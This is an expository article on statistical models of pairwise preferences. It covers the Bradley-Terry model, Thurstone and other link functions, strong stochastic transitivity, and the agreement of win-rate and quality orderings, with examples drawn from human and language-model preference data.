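# Bradley-Terry and strong stochastic transitivity models of pairwise preferences, and why their orderings agree

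## Noisy comparisons, win probabilities and the two kinds of score

A pairwise comparison records which of two items wins. The items can be chess players, wines, essays or two language models' answers to the same question, and winning can mean a checkmate or a reader's preference. For about a century, statisticians and psychologists have studied how to turn many such results into a ranking. The results conflict because the weaker player sometimes wins, and a reader who preferred one essay on Monday may prefer the other on Thursday. A ranking method therefore needs a model of the win probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a number and calculates each win probability from the difference between two items' numbers. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) is a weaker assumption that requires only an order of the items in which a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against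 every opponent. Under either assumption, ranking the items by average win rate gives the model's order, apart from ties.

### Why people compare instead of rating

To measure the quality of ten essays, we could ask readers to mark each one out of 100 or to say which of two essays is better. Marks carry more information in principle, since a mark can take a hundred values rather than two, and the comparisons can be worked out from the marks. But some readers mark more harshly than others, and one reader's standards can drift over an afternoon. Comparisons avoid much of this calibration problem, because a generous reader is generous to both essays.

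Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two methods in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, some of whom typed in a number for every question while the others saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers converted the typed numbers into comparisons and counted errors in both groups. For distances between cities, the converted numbers gave the wrong order 46% of the time and the direct comparisons 17%. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. Advertising taglines have no right answer, so there the researchers counted disagreements between participants, and the rates were nearly the same, at 31% and 29%. The groups making comparisons finished sooner in all seven experiments.

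Comparisons can be less noisy than ratings and still give worse estimates, because each comparison yields only a single bit. Shah and colleagues proved that comparisons lead to better final estimates only when their noise is low enough relative to the noise in the ratings, and they advise testing both on a few questions with known answers. A smaller, more recent experiment gives qualified support for comparisons. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, asked eight people how well captions fitted images. Any two raters agreed on 95% of the comparisons on average, but in many of these one caption fitted its image much better than the other did. When both captions described the same image and were closer in quality, agreement fell to 90%. Comparisons took about 9.5 seconds each and ratings took 10.2, but the difference was not significant.

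When the judges are language models, the advantage of comparisons over separate scores can reverse. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had language models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting flipped about 35% of the verdicts when the models compared the answers directly, and 9% when they scored each answer separately. Common practice in training language models nonetheless favours comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

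### Why the same comparison comes out differently

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that one observer gives different verdicts on the same pair on different occasions. In his account, each item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and the observer picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The fluctuations reverse the verdict often when the two typical values are close together and rarely when they are far apart.

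A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fits this picture. Ten people returned after three days to 75 pairs of chatbot answers that they had already judged, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If people chose their usual favourite with the same probability p in every pair, independently on each occasion and with no ties, their two choices would match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. Ratings fluctuate too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave the same chatbot reply scores of 87 and 54.

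People also disagree with each other. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers, and their agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator saw a tie and the other saw a winner. When both picked a winner, they mostly picked the same one.

### The matrix of win probabilities

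All this variation can go into one number per pair. The win probability M_ij is the chance that item i beats item j in a single comparison. If every comparison has exactly one winner, then M_ij + M_ji = 1, and by convention M_ii = 1/2. With n items these numbers fill a square table, the win-probability matrix. Here is an invented one for three summaries, A, B and C, of the same news article:

| | against A | against B | against C | average of the row |
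|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Readers prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and A to C four times in five. In the matrix of these win probabilities, the entries below the diagonal follow from those above it, so three numbers determine the whole matrix. For 100 items, it takes 4,950 numbers, one for each pair. Researchers observe only wins and losses, and have to estimate the matrix entries from them.

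### Two quantities that both go by the name "score"

The last column of the table holds the win-rate score of each summary, also known as its Borda score:

τ_i = (M_i1 + M_i2 + … + M_in) / n

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe τ_i as the probability that item i beats an item drawn at random from the whole collection. (The draw may pick i itself, but this adds the same 1/2 to every item's sum, so it doesn't change the order.) The definition works for any matrix of win probabilities, without assuming a model of where they come from. τ_i is also easy to estimate when every pair meets equally often, because the items' win counts are enough. Chess organisers were using win counts long before anyone wrote down the formula. Zermelo, in *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (English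 edition 2001), opens with tournaments in which each player meets every other a fixed number of times and the number of games won decides the ranking.

The other "score" is the quality w_i, a hidden number in a model. In a difference model, the win probability depends only on the gap between two qualities: M_ij = F(w_i − w_j), where the link function F is a curve that never falls as the gap grows. The Bradley-Terry model uses the logistic curve for F, and the qualities 1.39, 0.69 and 0 then reproduce the table for A, B and C. Adding 10 to each quality gives the same table, because only the gaps matter. An analyst can estimate qualities only after choosing a curve, and for some matrices no qualities fit, whatever the curve.

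Changing the collection can change the win-rate scores but not the qualities. Suppose we add a fourth summary exactly as weak as C. The win-rate score of A rises from 0.66 to 0.69 and that of B from 0.50 to 0.54, because each now has one more weak opponent. The two sets of numbers therefore need not match, but they may still put the summaries in the same order, and the central question is when they do.

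In the example, both kinds of score put A first and C last. Shah and Wainwright point out that the two orders agree in every difference model with a strictly increasing curve. They also note that in the SST class, which has no qualities, the win-rate scores agree with the assumed order. An analyst who cares only about the ranking could then count wins without fitting a model. But real comparisons need not obey either model. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model will usually produce qualities even when no qualities could have generated the data, and it is harder to establish whether their order still matches the win rates.

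### Three meanings of "consistent"

Writers on comparisons use the word "consistent" for three different properties. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) uses two of these senses on its first page, where it says that comparisons may be "inconsistent" and calls an estimator "statistically consistent".

Applied to a set of judgments, the word often means free of cycles: nobody has preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith built a test based on counting these cycles, or circular triads, according to *The number of circular triads in a pairwise comparison matrix*. A few cycles in the judgments are only weak evidence of a cycle in the underlying probabilities. If readers compare each pair of summaries in the table once, the result is a cycle with probability 8/45, or about 18%, even though the probabilities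 put A, B and C in a clear order. By contrast, more data will not remove a cycle in the probabilities themselves, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A set of scores can be called "consistent" if it puts the items in the true order. Sun and Shen (2024) call this order consistency in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Scores of 100, 3 and 2 for A, B and C are order consistent, even though they would predict the win probabilities very poorly. Thurstone noted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that judgments of taste have no objective standard of correctness, so the proportions are only "proportions of similar judgments". For these judgments, the true order is the one given by the win probabilities among the people judging, and an outside expert might well dispute it.

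Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Win rates from balanced comparisons are consistent in this sense even when the individual judgments contain many cycles. A fit with the wrong link function may have order consistency without statistical consistency, because it can converge to the wrong values for the items' qualities and still rank every item correctly.

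### Likelihood and maximum likelihood

Most methods for estimating qualities use the likelihood. The likelihood of a candidate set of qualities is the probability of the observed results under the model with those qualities. Suppose that A beat B in seven comparisons out of ten. If the true win probability is p, this particular run of wins and losses has probability p⁷(1 − p)³, which is about 0.0010 for p = 0.5, 0.0022 for p = 0.7 and 0.0005 for p = 0.9. The likelihood is highest at p = 0.7, the observed share of wins.

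With more items, the analyst multiplies one factor F(w_i − w_j) for every comparison, where i is the winner and j the loser, and searches for the qualities that make the product largest. These qualities are the maximum likelihood fit. Multiplying is valid only if the comparisons are independent. The fit can rarely match every observed proportion, because each item has the same quality against all its opponents. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course materials, describes the method as the most common approach and warns that it gives a single best estimate with no indication of its uncertainty.

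### A short history

Thurstone's 1927 paper dealt with psychological measurement, including the excellence of handwriting specimens. In its simplest version, his model is a difference model whose link function comes from the normal distribution. In a 1929 paper on chess, the set theorist Ernst Zermelo gave each player a positive playing strength, made the chances of winning proportional to the strengths, and estimated them by maximum likelihood. Hardly anyone followed it up, and Glickman writes in *Introductory note to 1928* that the field was mostly dormant for about 25 years. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model, which is now named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* notes that they recommended comparing items by the logarithms of the strengths, which are the qualities w_i, because these lie on a linear scale.

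R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in a different way in 1959. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. For two items at a time, it yields the Bradley-Terry model, which many authors therefore call Bradley-Terry-Luce. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) collect this derivation and many others in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, and note that Thurstone's curve and the logistic one usually give very similar fits in practice. The SST condition also comes from the psychology of choice, where researchers wanted to test whether preferences were orderly without assuming any particular curve.

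Language model developers have since taken up the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses. In training, the items are responses, and developers use human comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a score. In evaluation, the items are the language models themselves. For example, annotators for *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, made 42,000 comparisons between replies, some written by people and the rest by 16 language models. A Bradley-Terry fit then converted these judgments into ratings like those used in chess.

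## The Bradley-Terry model: one number per item fixes every win probability

In the Bradley-Terry model, every item has a positive strength s_i, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined:

M_ij = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A summary of strength 8 therefore beats a summary of strength 4 with probability 8/12, or two times in three. The quality w_i is the natural logarithm of the strength. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s_i gives the same formula in terms of qualities:

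M_ij = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_i − w_j)))

This is the logistic function evaluated at w_i − w_j. It equals 1/2 when the two qualities are equal, and approaches but never reaches 1 as w_i − w_j grows.

The formula is simplest in odds. The odds of a win are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and here M_ij / M_ji = s_i / s_j. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(M_ij / M_ji) = w_i − w_j

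so the gap between two qualities is the log-odds of a win. A gap of 0.69 means odds of 2 to 1, and a gap of 2.20 means odds of 9 to 1. Chess players use the same model on another scale. Glickman traces Arpad Elo's rating system, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, back to Zermelo's formula. By the usual convention, 400 rating points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, so odds of 2 to 1 correspond to about 120 points.

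For a running example, take the summaries A, B and C from the previous section and add a fourth, D, which is half as strong as C. Strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 then give this matrix:

| | strength | quality | against A | against B | against C | against D | win-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.08 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.714 |
| B | 4 | 1.39 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.575 |
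| C | 2 | 0.69 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.425 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.286 |

Each step down the list halves the strength, so the stronger item's win probability depends only on the number of steps between the two items: 2/3 for neighbours, 4/5 for items two steps apart and 8/9 for items three steps apart. The qualities of A, B and C are each 0.69 higher than before, but the gaps between them are the same, so their win probabilities against each other are unchanged.

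### Odds multiply along a chain

The odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, because the strength of B cancels: (s_A / s_B) × (s_B / s_C) = s_A / s_C. In the table this is 2 × 2 = 4, and odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.8. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, writes the rule directly in win probabilities:

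M_ik = M_ij M_jk / (M_ij M_jk + M_ji M_kj)

The win probabilities for A over B and B over C therefore determine the probability for A over C. If readers prefer A to B two times in three, and B to C two times in three, then under the model they prefer A to C exactly four times in five. No Bradley-Terry model can combine those first two probabilities with a preference for A over C of seven or nine times in ten, even though either rate would also put A ahead of C.

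Rearranging the rule gives a statement about cycles:

M_ij M_jk M_ki = M_ik M_kj M_ji

Suppose readers compare each pair among three items once. The left side of the cycle rule is the probability that i beats j, j beats k and k beats i, and the right side is the probability of the reverse cycle, so the two cycles are equally likely. For A, B and C, each has probability 4/45, and together they make up the 8/45 of the previous section. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, one cycle is certain and the other impossible. Hamilton and colleagues mention that some writers call the cycle rule an "arbitrage free" condition. When exchange rates are consistent, a trader who changes money around a loop of currencies ends up with the original sum. Similarly, the odds around any loop of items multiply to 1, as in 2 × 2 × 1/4.

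The product rule is also enough to define the model, provided that every three items obey it and no win probability is 0 or 1. We can give any one item, say D, quality 0 and set every other item's quality to its log-odds against D. By the product rule, the log-odds of i against j are the log-odds of i against D, which are w_i, plus those of D against j, which are −w_j. The sum is w_i − w_j, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. An analyst who knows the win probabilities can therefore check whether they fit the model three items at a time, without fitting the model itself.

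### How many numbers are free

With the reference item's quality set to 0, the model has n − 1 free numbers, while an unrestricted matrix has n(n − 1)/2. For the four summaries the counts are 3 and 6. For 100 items, 99 numbers determine all 4,950 win probabilities through the product rule. Fang and colleagues describe this reduction as gaining parsimony but losing expressive power. The gain is considerable when data are scarce, because an analyst can predict the result between two items that nobody has compared from their results against others. Such predictions are accurate only to the extent that the product rule holds.

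The count is n − 1 rather than n because only the gaps between qualities, or equivalently the ratios of strengths, affect the win probabilities. The analyst therefore needs a convention to get a unique answer. Glickman writes that Zermelo made the strengths sum to 1, and in the chess example to 100, whereas modern analysts usually make the qualities sum to 0. Under the modern convention, the four summaries have qualities of 1.04, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.04, which give the same matrix as before.

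Some statements about qualities therefore have no meaning. In the table, the quality of A is three times that of C, but after centring, one is positive and the other negative. Statements about gaps in quality or ratios of strengths hold under every convention. An analyst who fits two collections separately gets two unrelated zero points, and so can't relate a quality of 1.5 in one to a quality of 1.2 in the other until someone compares items across the two.

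### Where the formula comes from

According to Glickman, Zermelo asserted the formula without justifying it. Hamilton and colleagues list about two dozen justifications that later writers have given, but warn that several nearly restate one another. The justifications differ mainly in what they assume about the people or processes behind the comparisons.

The most direct approach is to assume that odds multiply, as the statistician I. J. Good did in *On the Marking of Chess-Players* (1955), which proposed a grading system for chess. As Hamilton and colleagues present it, the motivation is that a weaker opponent should be weaker for everyone, so if B is more likely to beat D than to beat C, A should be too. Multiplying odds guarantees this, but so do many other rules. In 1983, Thomas Jech gave another argument for the case where A and C never meet but both have faced B. His method counts A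 as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as the winner if both results go the other way, and ignores mixed results. With the numbers in the table, A wins with odds of 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. Jech called this the "one and only one correct way" to compare records in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument indeed doesn't guarantee that a direct comparison of A and C would agree with the indirect one.

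Luce's choice axiom covers choices from sets of any size. It gives the choice probabilities for any smaller set by taking the remaining items' probabilities in the full set and rescaling them to add up to 1. Suppose a reader who sees all four summaries picks A, B, C and D with probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. If offered only A and B, the reader picks A with probability 8/12, which is the Bradley-Terry value. The strengths are the choice probabilities from the full set, up to a common factor.

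The axiom is a much stronger assumption than the pairwise formula, and its best-known difficulty arises only with three or more options. Fang and colleagues call it the red bus–blue bus problem. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. Under the axiom, the probability of driving must drop from 1/2 to 1/3, although the commuter has gained no real alternative. The example counts against the axiom but not against the Bradley-Terry model of pairs, because every pairwise win probability is 1/2 and three equal strengths reproduce these probabilities exactly.

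Another difficulty is that, under Luce's axiom, the probability of a ranking usually depends on how the person produces it. A person can rank three items by picking the best and then the better of the other two, or by picking the worst and then the worse of the other two. If the choices in both directions satisfy the axiom, the two procedures give every ranking the same probability only when the person is indifferent between all three items. This matters little in practice, since Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, reports a computer search in which the two probabilities never differed by more than 0.05.

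The model also follows from Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions if the noise has a different distribution. Suppose each impression is the item's quality plus a random noise term, drawn independently from the same distribution for every item. (Noise that raises both impressions equally, such as a reader's good mood, would cancel out.) Yellott credits Adams and Messick with proving in 1957 that these assumptions yield the Bradley-Terry model exactly when the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. Holman and Marley later found that noise with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side, meets this condition.

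The result is easier to see as a race between alarms. Each item's alarm goes off after a random, exponentially distributed time, at a rate equal to the item's strength. An alarm with rate 8 goes off before one with rate 4 with probability 8/12. Minus the logarithm of the waiting time is the item's quality plus Gumbel noise, so the first alarm always belongs to the item with the strongest impression. Hamilton and colleagues give a sports version, in which two teams score at random at rates equal to their strengths and the first goal wins.

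Hamilton and colleagues attribute a psychological argument for Gumbel noise to Thompson and Singh (1967). If an impression is the strongest of many small stimuli, its distribution is often close to a Gumbel, whereas averaging the stimuli leads to the normal distribution and hence to Thurstone's model. Yellott showed that pairwise comparisons cannot confirm that the noise is Gumbel, because other, more contrived distributions also have logistic differences and so give identical win probabilities for every pair. Only choices among three or more items identify the Gumbel uniquely. Yellott also found a more intuitive condition that does so. Someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk should pick coffee just as often when there are ten identical servings of each. Among models with independent noise of this kind, only the Gumbel one always has this property.

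A derivation from maximum entropy needs no account of how people choose. Suppose an analyst knows every item's win-rate score and wants to fill in the matrix while assuming as little else as possible. The entropy of one comparison, −M_ij log M_ij − M_ji log M_ji, measures how uncertain its result is and is largest when M_ij = 1/2. The analyst maximises the total entropy over all pairs while holding each item's score fixed. The standard method, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a number w_i to each item's constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each M_ij to zero:

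−log M_ij + log(1 − M_ij) + w_i − w_j = 0

Moving the logarithms to the other side gives log-odds of w_i − w_j, so the multipliers are the Bradley-Terry qualities.

Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, credit this argument to Harry Joe. They infer from it that, for any true win probabilities, some Bradley-Terry model gives the same win-rate scores, except in extreme cases where one group of items always beats the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, every item has a win-rate score of 1/2, and so does every item in a Bradley-Terry model with three equal strengths. Win-rate scores alone are therefore almost never evidence against the model. The derivation also depends on entropy being the right function to maximise. Aldous and Kolesnik point out that maximising a different function in the same way gives a different link function, the Cauchy curve, which can also match essentially any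 set of win-rate scores.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be derived from win totals, an argument Hamilton and colleagues attribute to Bühlmann and Huber (1963). Suppose the items' win totals contain all the information the results give about their strengths. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, reversing all three results still leaves each item with one win and one loss. The two sets of results must then be equally probable, whatever the strengths. This is the cycle rule again, and the Bradley-Terry model follows from it. Sports leagues that rank teams by wins after every team has played every other already treat the totals as sufficient, so the argument has some force there. It is weaker for essays or chatbot answers, which have no such custom.

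### Other link functions

Other difference models keep one quality per item but replace the logistic curve with another link function F, such as the cumulative normal curve in the simplest version of Thurstone's model. Every link function must satisfy F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so that M_ij and M_ji add up to 1.

Richard Dawkins proposed a model in 1969 that amounts to another choice of F. Each option has a threshold, which is lower for options the chooser likes more, and the chooser's level of excitation varies at random. If the level exceeds only one threshold, the chooser takes that option. If it exceeds both, the chooser picks at random, and if it exceeds neither, the level is drawn again. Yellott showed that for pairs this is a difference model whose curve comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails.

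F can even be a step function, so that the better item wins 75% of the time however large the gap in quality. In that case, we can infer only the order of the qualities from the win probabilities, not their spacing. An analyst can calculate the gaps from the win probabilities if F is strictly increasing and known. If F is unknown, even the unit of quality is arbitrary, because doubling all the qualities and stretching F to match leaves every win probability the same. Shah and colleagues therefore restrict all qualities to the range from −1 to 1.

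The multiplication of odds is special to the logistic curve. For any other strictly increasing curve, the corresponding rule is to convert two win probabilities into gaps, add the gaps and convert the sum back:

M_ik = F(F⁻¹(M_ij) + F⁻¹(M_jk))

All difference models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but they also restrict the win probabilities among any four items, which Shah and colleagues illustrate with cars. If car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, then w_1 − w_2 must be larger than w_3 − w_4. It follows that w_1 − w_3 is larger than w_2 − w_4, so car 1 must beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4.

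Buyers who care about two things can break this rule. In Shah and colleagues' example, four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre of fuel. Buyers always take the more economical car if it travels at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise choose mainly by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8. But car 1 beats car 3 with probability only 7/8, while car 2 always beats car 4 because it travels 12 kilometres further. No choice of curve can fit these probabilities as long as each car has a single number.

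### Logistic or normal?

Link functions can be compared by how they combine two win probabilities. The table shows the probability that A beats C under three link functions when A beats B and B beats C at the same rate.

| A beats B, and B beats C | Bradley-Terry (logistic) | Thurstone (normal) | Dawkins (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.680 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.806 | 0.778 |
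| 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.954 | 0.920 |
| 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.980 |

Thurstone's model always makes slightly more extreme predictions than Bradley and Terry's. Luce published a similar comparison in 1959, and Yellott adds that all three models fitted Dawkins's data very well.

The logistic and normal curves nearly agree because, over most of their range, one is almost a stretched copy of the other. Yellott proved that two strictly increasing curves give exactly the same possible win probabilities only if one is a stretched copy of the other. A win probability of 0.667 corresponds to a quality gap of 0.69 on the logistic curve and 0.43 on the normal one, a ratio of 1.61. The ratio is 1.71 at 0.9 and rises to 1.98 at 0.99. Switching from one model to the other therefore rescales all the qualities by roughly the same factor and changes the fitted probabilities little, except for very uneven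 pairs.

Telling the curves apart takes a lot of data. Even if we knew both shorter-range rates were exactly 2/3, it would take roughly 20,000 comparisons of A with C before the difference between 0.800 and 0.806 reached two standard errors. Uneven pairs are more informative. With shorter-range rates of 0.9, C should beat A about 12 times in 1,000 under Bradley-Terry and 5 times under Thurstone, so around 1,000 comparisons would be enough. In practice, however, the analyst also has to estimate the shorter-range rates, and a small error in them could hide the difference. If they were really 0.93, Bradley-Terry would also predict about 6 upsets in 1,000. Many studies also deliberately avoid uneven pairs because the results are so predictable.

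Hamilton and colleagues describe a family of models, due to Stern, that connects the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Two teams score at random, as before, but the winner is the first to reach r goals. With r = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, and as r grows it approaches Thurstone's. Increasing r makes the better team more likely to win, and it also slightly changes the shape of the curve.

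Since the fits are so similar, researchers usually choose between the models for convenience. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which describes software for behavioural researchers, favours Bradley-Terry because it is widely used in the field, has many extensions and is easier to compute. Computation is easier because the logistic curve has a simple formula, whereas the normal curve requires an integral.

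Formal tests can check the choice of curve when there are enough data. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops one for the Bradley-Terry model, and *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) extends the approach to other curves (link functions) that the analyst specifies in advance. The size of the departure that the later test can detect depends on which items people have compared with each other (the comparison graph). If the comparisons form only a chain, such as A with B and B with C, some set of qualities will fit any win rates, so the data can't test the curve. The data can contradict the model only if the comparisons form a loop, as when A is also compared with C.

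## Strong stochastic transitivity: an order without numbers

An analyst who distrusts every link function can drop the curve and assume only an order. Under strong stochastic transitivity (SST), the items have an order in which, whenever i is above j,

M_ik ≥ M_jk for every item k.

In words, a higher-ranked item is at least as likely as a lower-ranked one to beat any given opponent. We can call this row dominance, because each entry in the sorted win-probability matrix is at least as large as the entry directly below it. In the matrix for the four summaries, B's row (0.333, 0.500, 0.667, 0.800) exceeds C's row (0.200, 0.333, 0.500, 0.667) in every column.

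Setting k = j gives M_ij ≥ M_jj = 1/2, so the higher item also wins at least half of its direct comparisons with the lower one. Because M_ki = 1 − M_ik, every opponent does at least as well against a lower item as against a higher one. The entries of a sorted matrix therefore never fall from left to right or rise from top to bottom, and SST doesn't restrict them in any other way.

Psychologists and economists more often define SST through triples of items:

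if M_ij ≥ 1/2 and M_jk ≥ 1/2, then M_ik ≥ max(M_ij, M_jk).

If the first two rates are both 2/3, the third must be 0.8 under the Bradley-Terry model, but the triple condition allows any value from 2/3 to 1.

### Why the two definitions agree, apart from ties

Aldous and Kolesnik write that the equivalence of the two definitions is apparently well known, but that they could find no published proof and so wrote their own. The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak had already done most of the work. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, start from the triple condition and two items with M_ij ≥ 1/2, and show that M_ik ≥ M_jk for any third item k. There are three places where k can stand:

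- **Below both.** Here M_jk ≥ 1/2, and the triple condition for i, j and k gives M_ik ≥ M_jk directly.
- **Between them.** Here M_ik ≥ 1/2 and M_jk < 1/2, so there is nothing left to prove.
- **Above both.** Here k beats i more than half the time, and i beats j at least half the time. The triple condition for k, i and j gives M_kj ≥ M_ki. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives M_jk ≤ M_ik.

Row dominance also requires a single order of all the items. The triple condition provides one, because if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least half the time. We can therefore sort the items so that each one beats every later one at least half the time, with tied items in either order.

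Conversely, row dominance implies the triple condition if no two items tie at exactly 1/2. If M_ij and M_jk are both at least 1/2, then i is above j and j is above k. Since i is above j, M_ik ≥ M_jk. Since j is above k, M_ji ≥ M_ki, which is the same as M_ik ≥ M_ij. These two lower bounds on M_ik are the triple condition.

This half of the proof can fail when there are ties. Suppose items 1 and 2 tie, item 1 always beats item 3, and item 2 beats item 3 three times in four. Row dominance holds in the order 1, 2, 3, but the triple condition fails. Since item 2 beats item 1 half the time and item 1 always beats item 3, the condition would require item 2 to always beat item 3. Aldous and Kolesnik's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that an item with a win probability of at least 1/2 against another must rank higher. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities.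 Part I*, gives another matrix with a tie that satisfies row dominance and violates the triple condition.

Row dominance is thus slightly more general, and it is the form that matters for ranking by win rate. We could not distinguish the two definitions with any finite number of comparisons, because mixing in a tiny share of comparisons that the higher item always wins removes the ties and preserves row dominance.

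### Every difference model satisfies SST

A difference model satisfies SST when the items are ordered by quality. If w_i ≥ w_j, then w_i − w_k ≥ w_j − w_k for every k. The link function never decreases, so F(w_i − w_k) ≥ F(w_j − w_k), which means M_ik ≥ M_jk. The argument works for any link function, including the logistic curve, the normal curve and a step function.

The triple condition also requires F(t) to be above 1/2 for every positive gap t. Shah and colleagues allow curves that are flat around zero. Suppose a taster can't detect a difference of up to a quarter of a spoonful of sugar, but always picks the sweeter cup when the difference is larger. Cups with 0.4, 0.2 and 0 spoonfuls satisfy row dominance. The unsweetened cup ties with the middle one, and the middle one ties with the sweetest, but the unsweetened cup never beats the sweetest. The triple condition therefore fails, even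 though the taster's choices come from a difference model.

### Four cars that no link function fits

The converse is false: a matrix can satisfy SST without coming from any difference model. Shah and colleagues' four cars, from the previous section, are an example. Their full matrix is:

| | against car 1 | against car 2 | against car 3 | against car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 4/8 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
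| Car 2 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 7/8 | 8/8 |
| Car 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 5/8 |
| Car 4 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 4/8 |

Each row is at least as large as the row below it, so SST holds. But no link function fits, because M_12 exceeds M_34 and M_24 exceeds M_13. With a link function, a higher win probability would mean a larger gap in quality, so the gaps from car 1 to car 2 and from car 2 to car 4 would add up to more than the gaps from car 1 to car 3 and from car 3 to car 4. This is impossible because both sums equal the gap from car 1 to car 4.

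A counterexample needs at least four items. Davidson and Marschak showed that we can always choose qualities for three items that satisfy the triple condition. We give the best item quality 1 and the worst quality 0, and place the middle one closer to whichever of them it has the more even contest with. The three gaps then have the same order as the three win probabilities, so some non-decreasing curve passes through all three points. For four items, they stated the further requirement that if M_ij ≥ M_kl, then M_ik ≥ M_jl. They named this the quadruple condition, and the cars violate it.

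With more items, even the quadruple condition may not be enough. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reports the exact requirement, which Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki proved in 2015 for strictly increasing curves and win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. It extends the argument about the two trips to lists of any length. If two lists of gaps must have the same total, there must be no way to pair them off so that every win probability in one list is at least as high as its partner in the other, and at least one is higher.

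Shah and colleagues' Proposition 1 extends the car example to any n ≥ 4 items. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for every such n, some SST matrices have a mean squared distance of at least c from every difference model, whatever its link function. The proof replaces each car with a quarter of the items and then picks one item from each group. In a difference model, M_12 may be no higher than M_34, although the true values are 6/8 and 5/8. If M_12 is higher, then M_13 must be at least as high as M_24, although the true values are 7/8 and 1. In both cases, two probabilities that should differ by 1/8 are equal or in the wrong order, so even the closest fit misses each by 1/16.

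Averaged over the whole matrix, these misses amount to a root-mean-square error of at least 1/32, or about 3 percentage points. This modest error doesn't shrink as the number of comparisons grows. Shah and colleagues note that a constant error also remains if any of the entries change by up to 1/32, as long as the matrix still satisfies SST. The proposition concerns only the probabilities, and qualities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 still rank the cars correctly under any strictly increasing curve.

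### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

SST is the strongest of three common conditions on triples. All three start from the premise that i beats j and j beats k at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires only that i beats k at least half the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires that i beats k at least as often as the smaller of the two other rates. He and Natenzon illustrate the conditions with rates of 0.6 for A over B and 0.8 for B over C:

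| Condition | Required rate for A over C | Example triple (A over B, B over C, A over C) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 0.5 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.55 |
| Moderate | at least 0.6 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Strong | at least 0.8 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.82 |
| Bradley-Terry | exactly 6/7, or about 0.857 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.857 |

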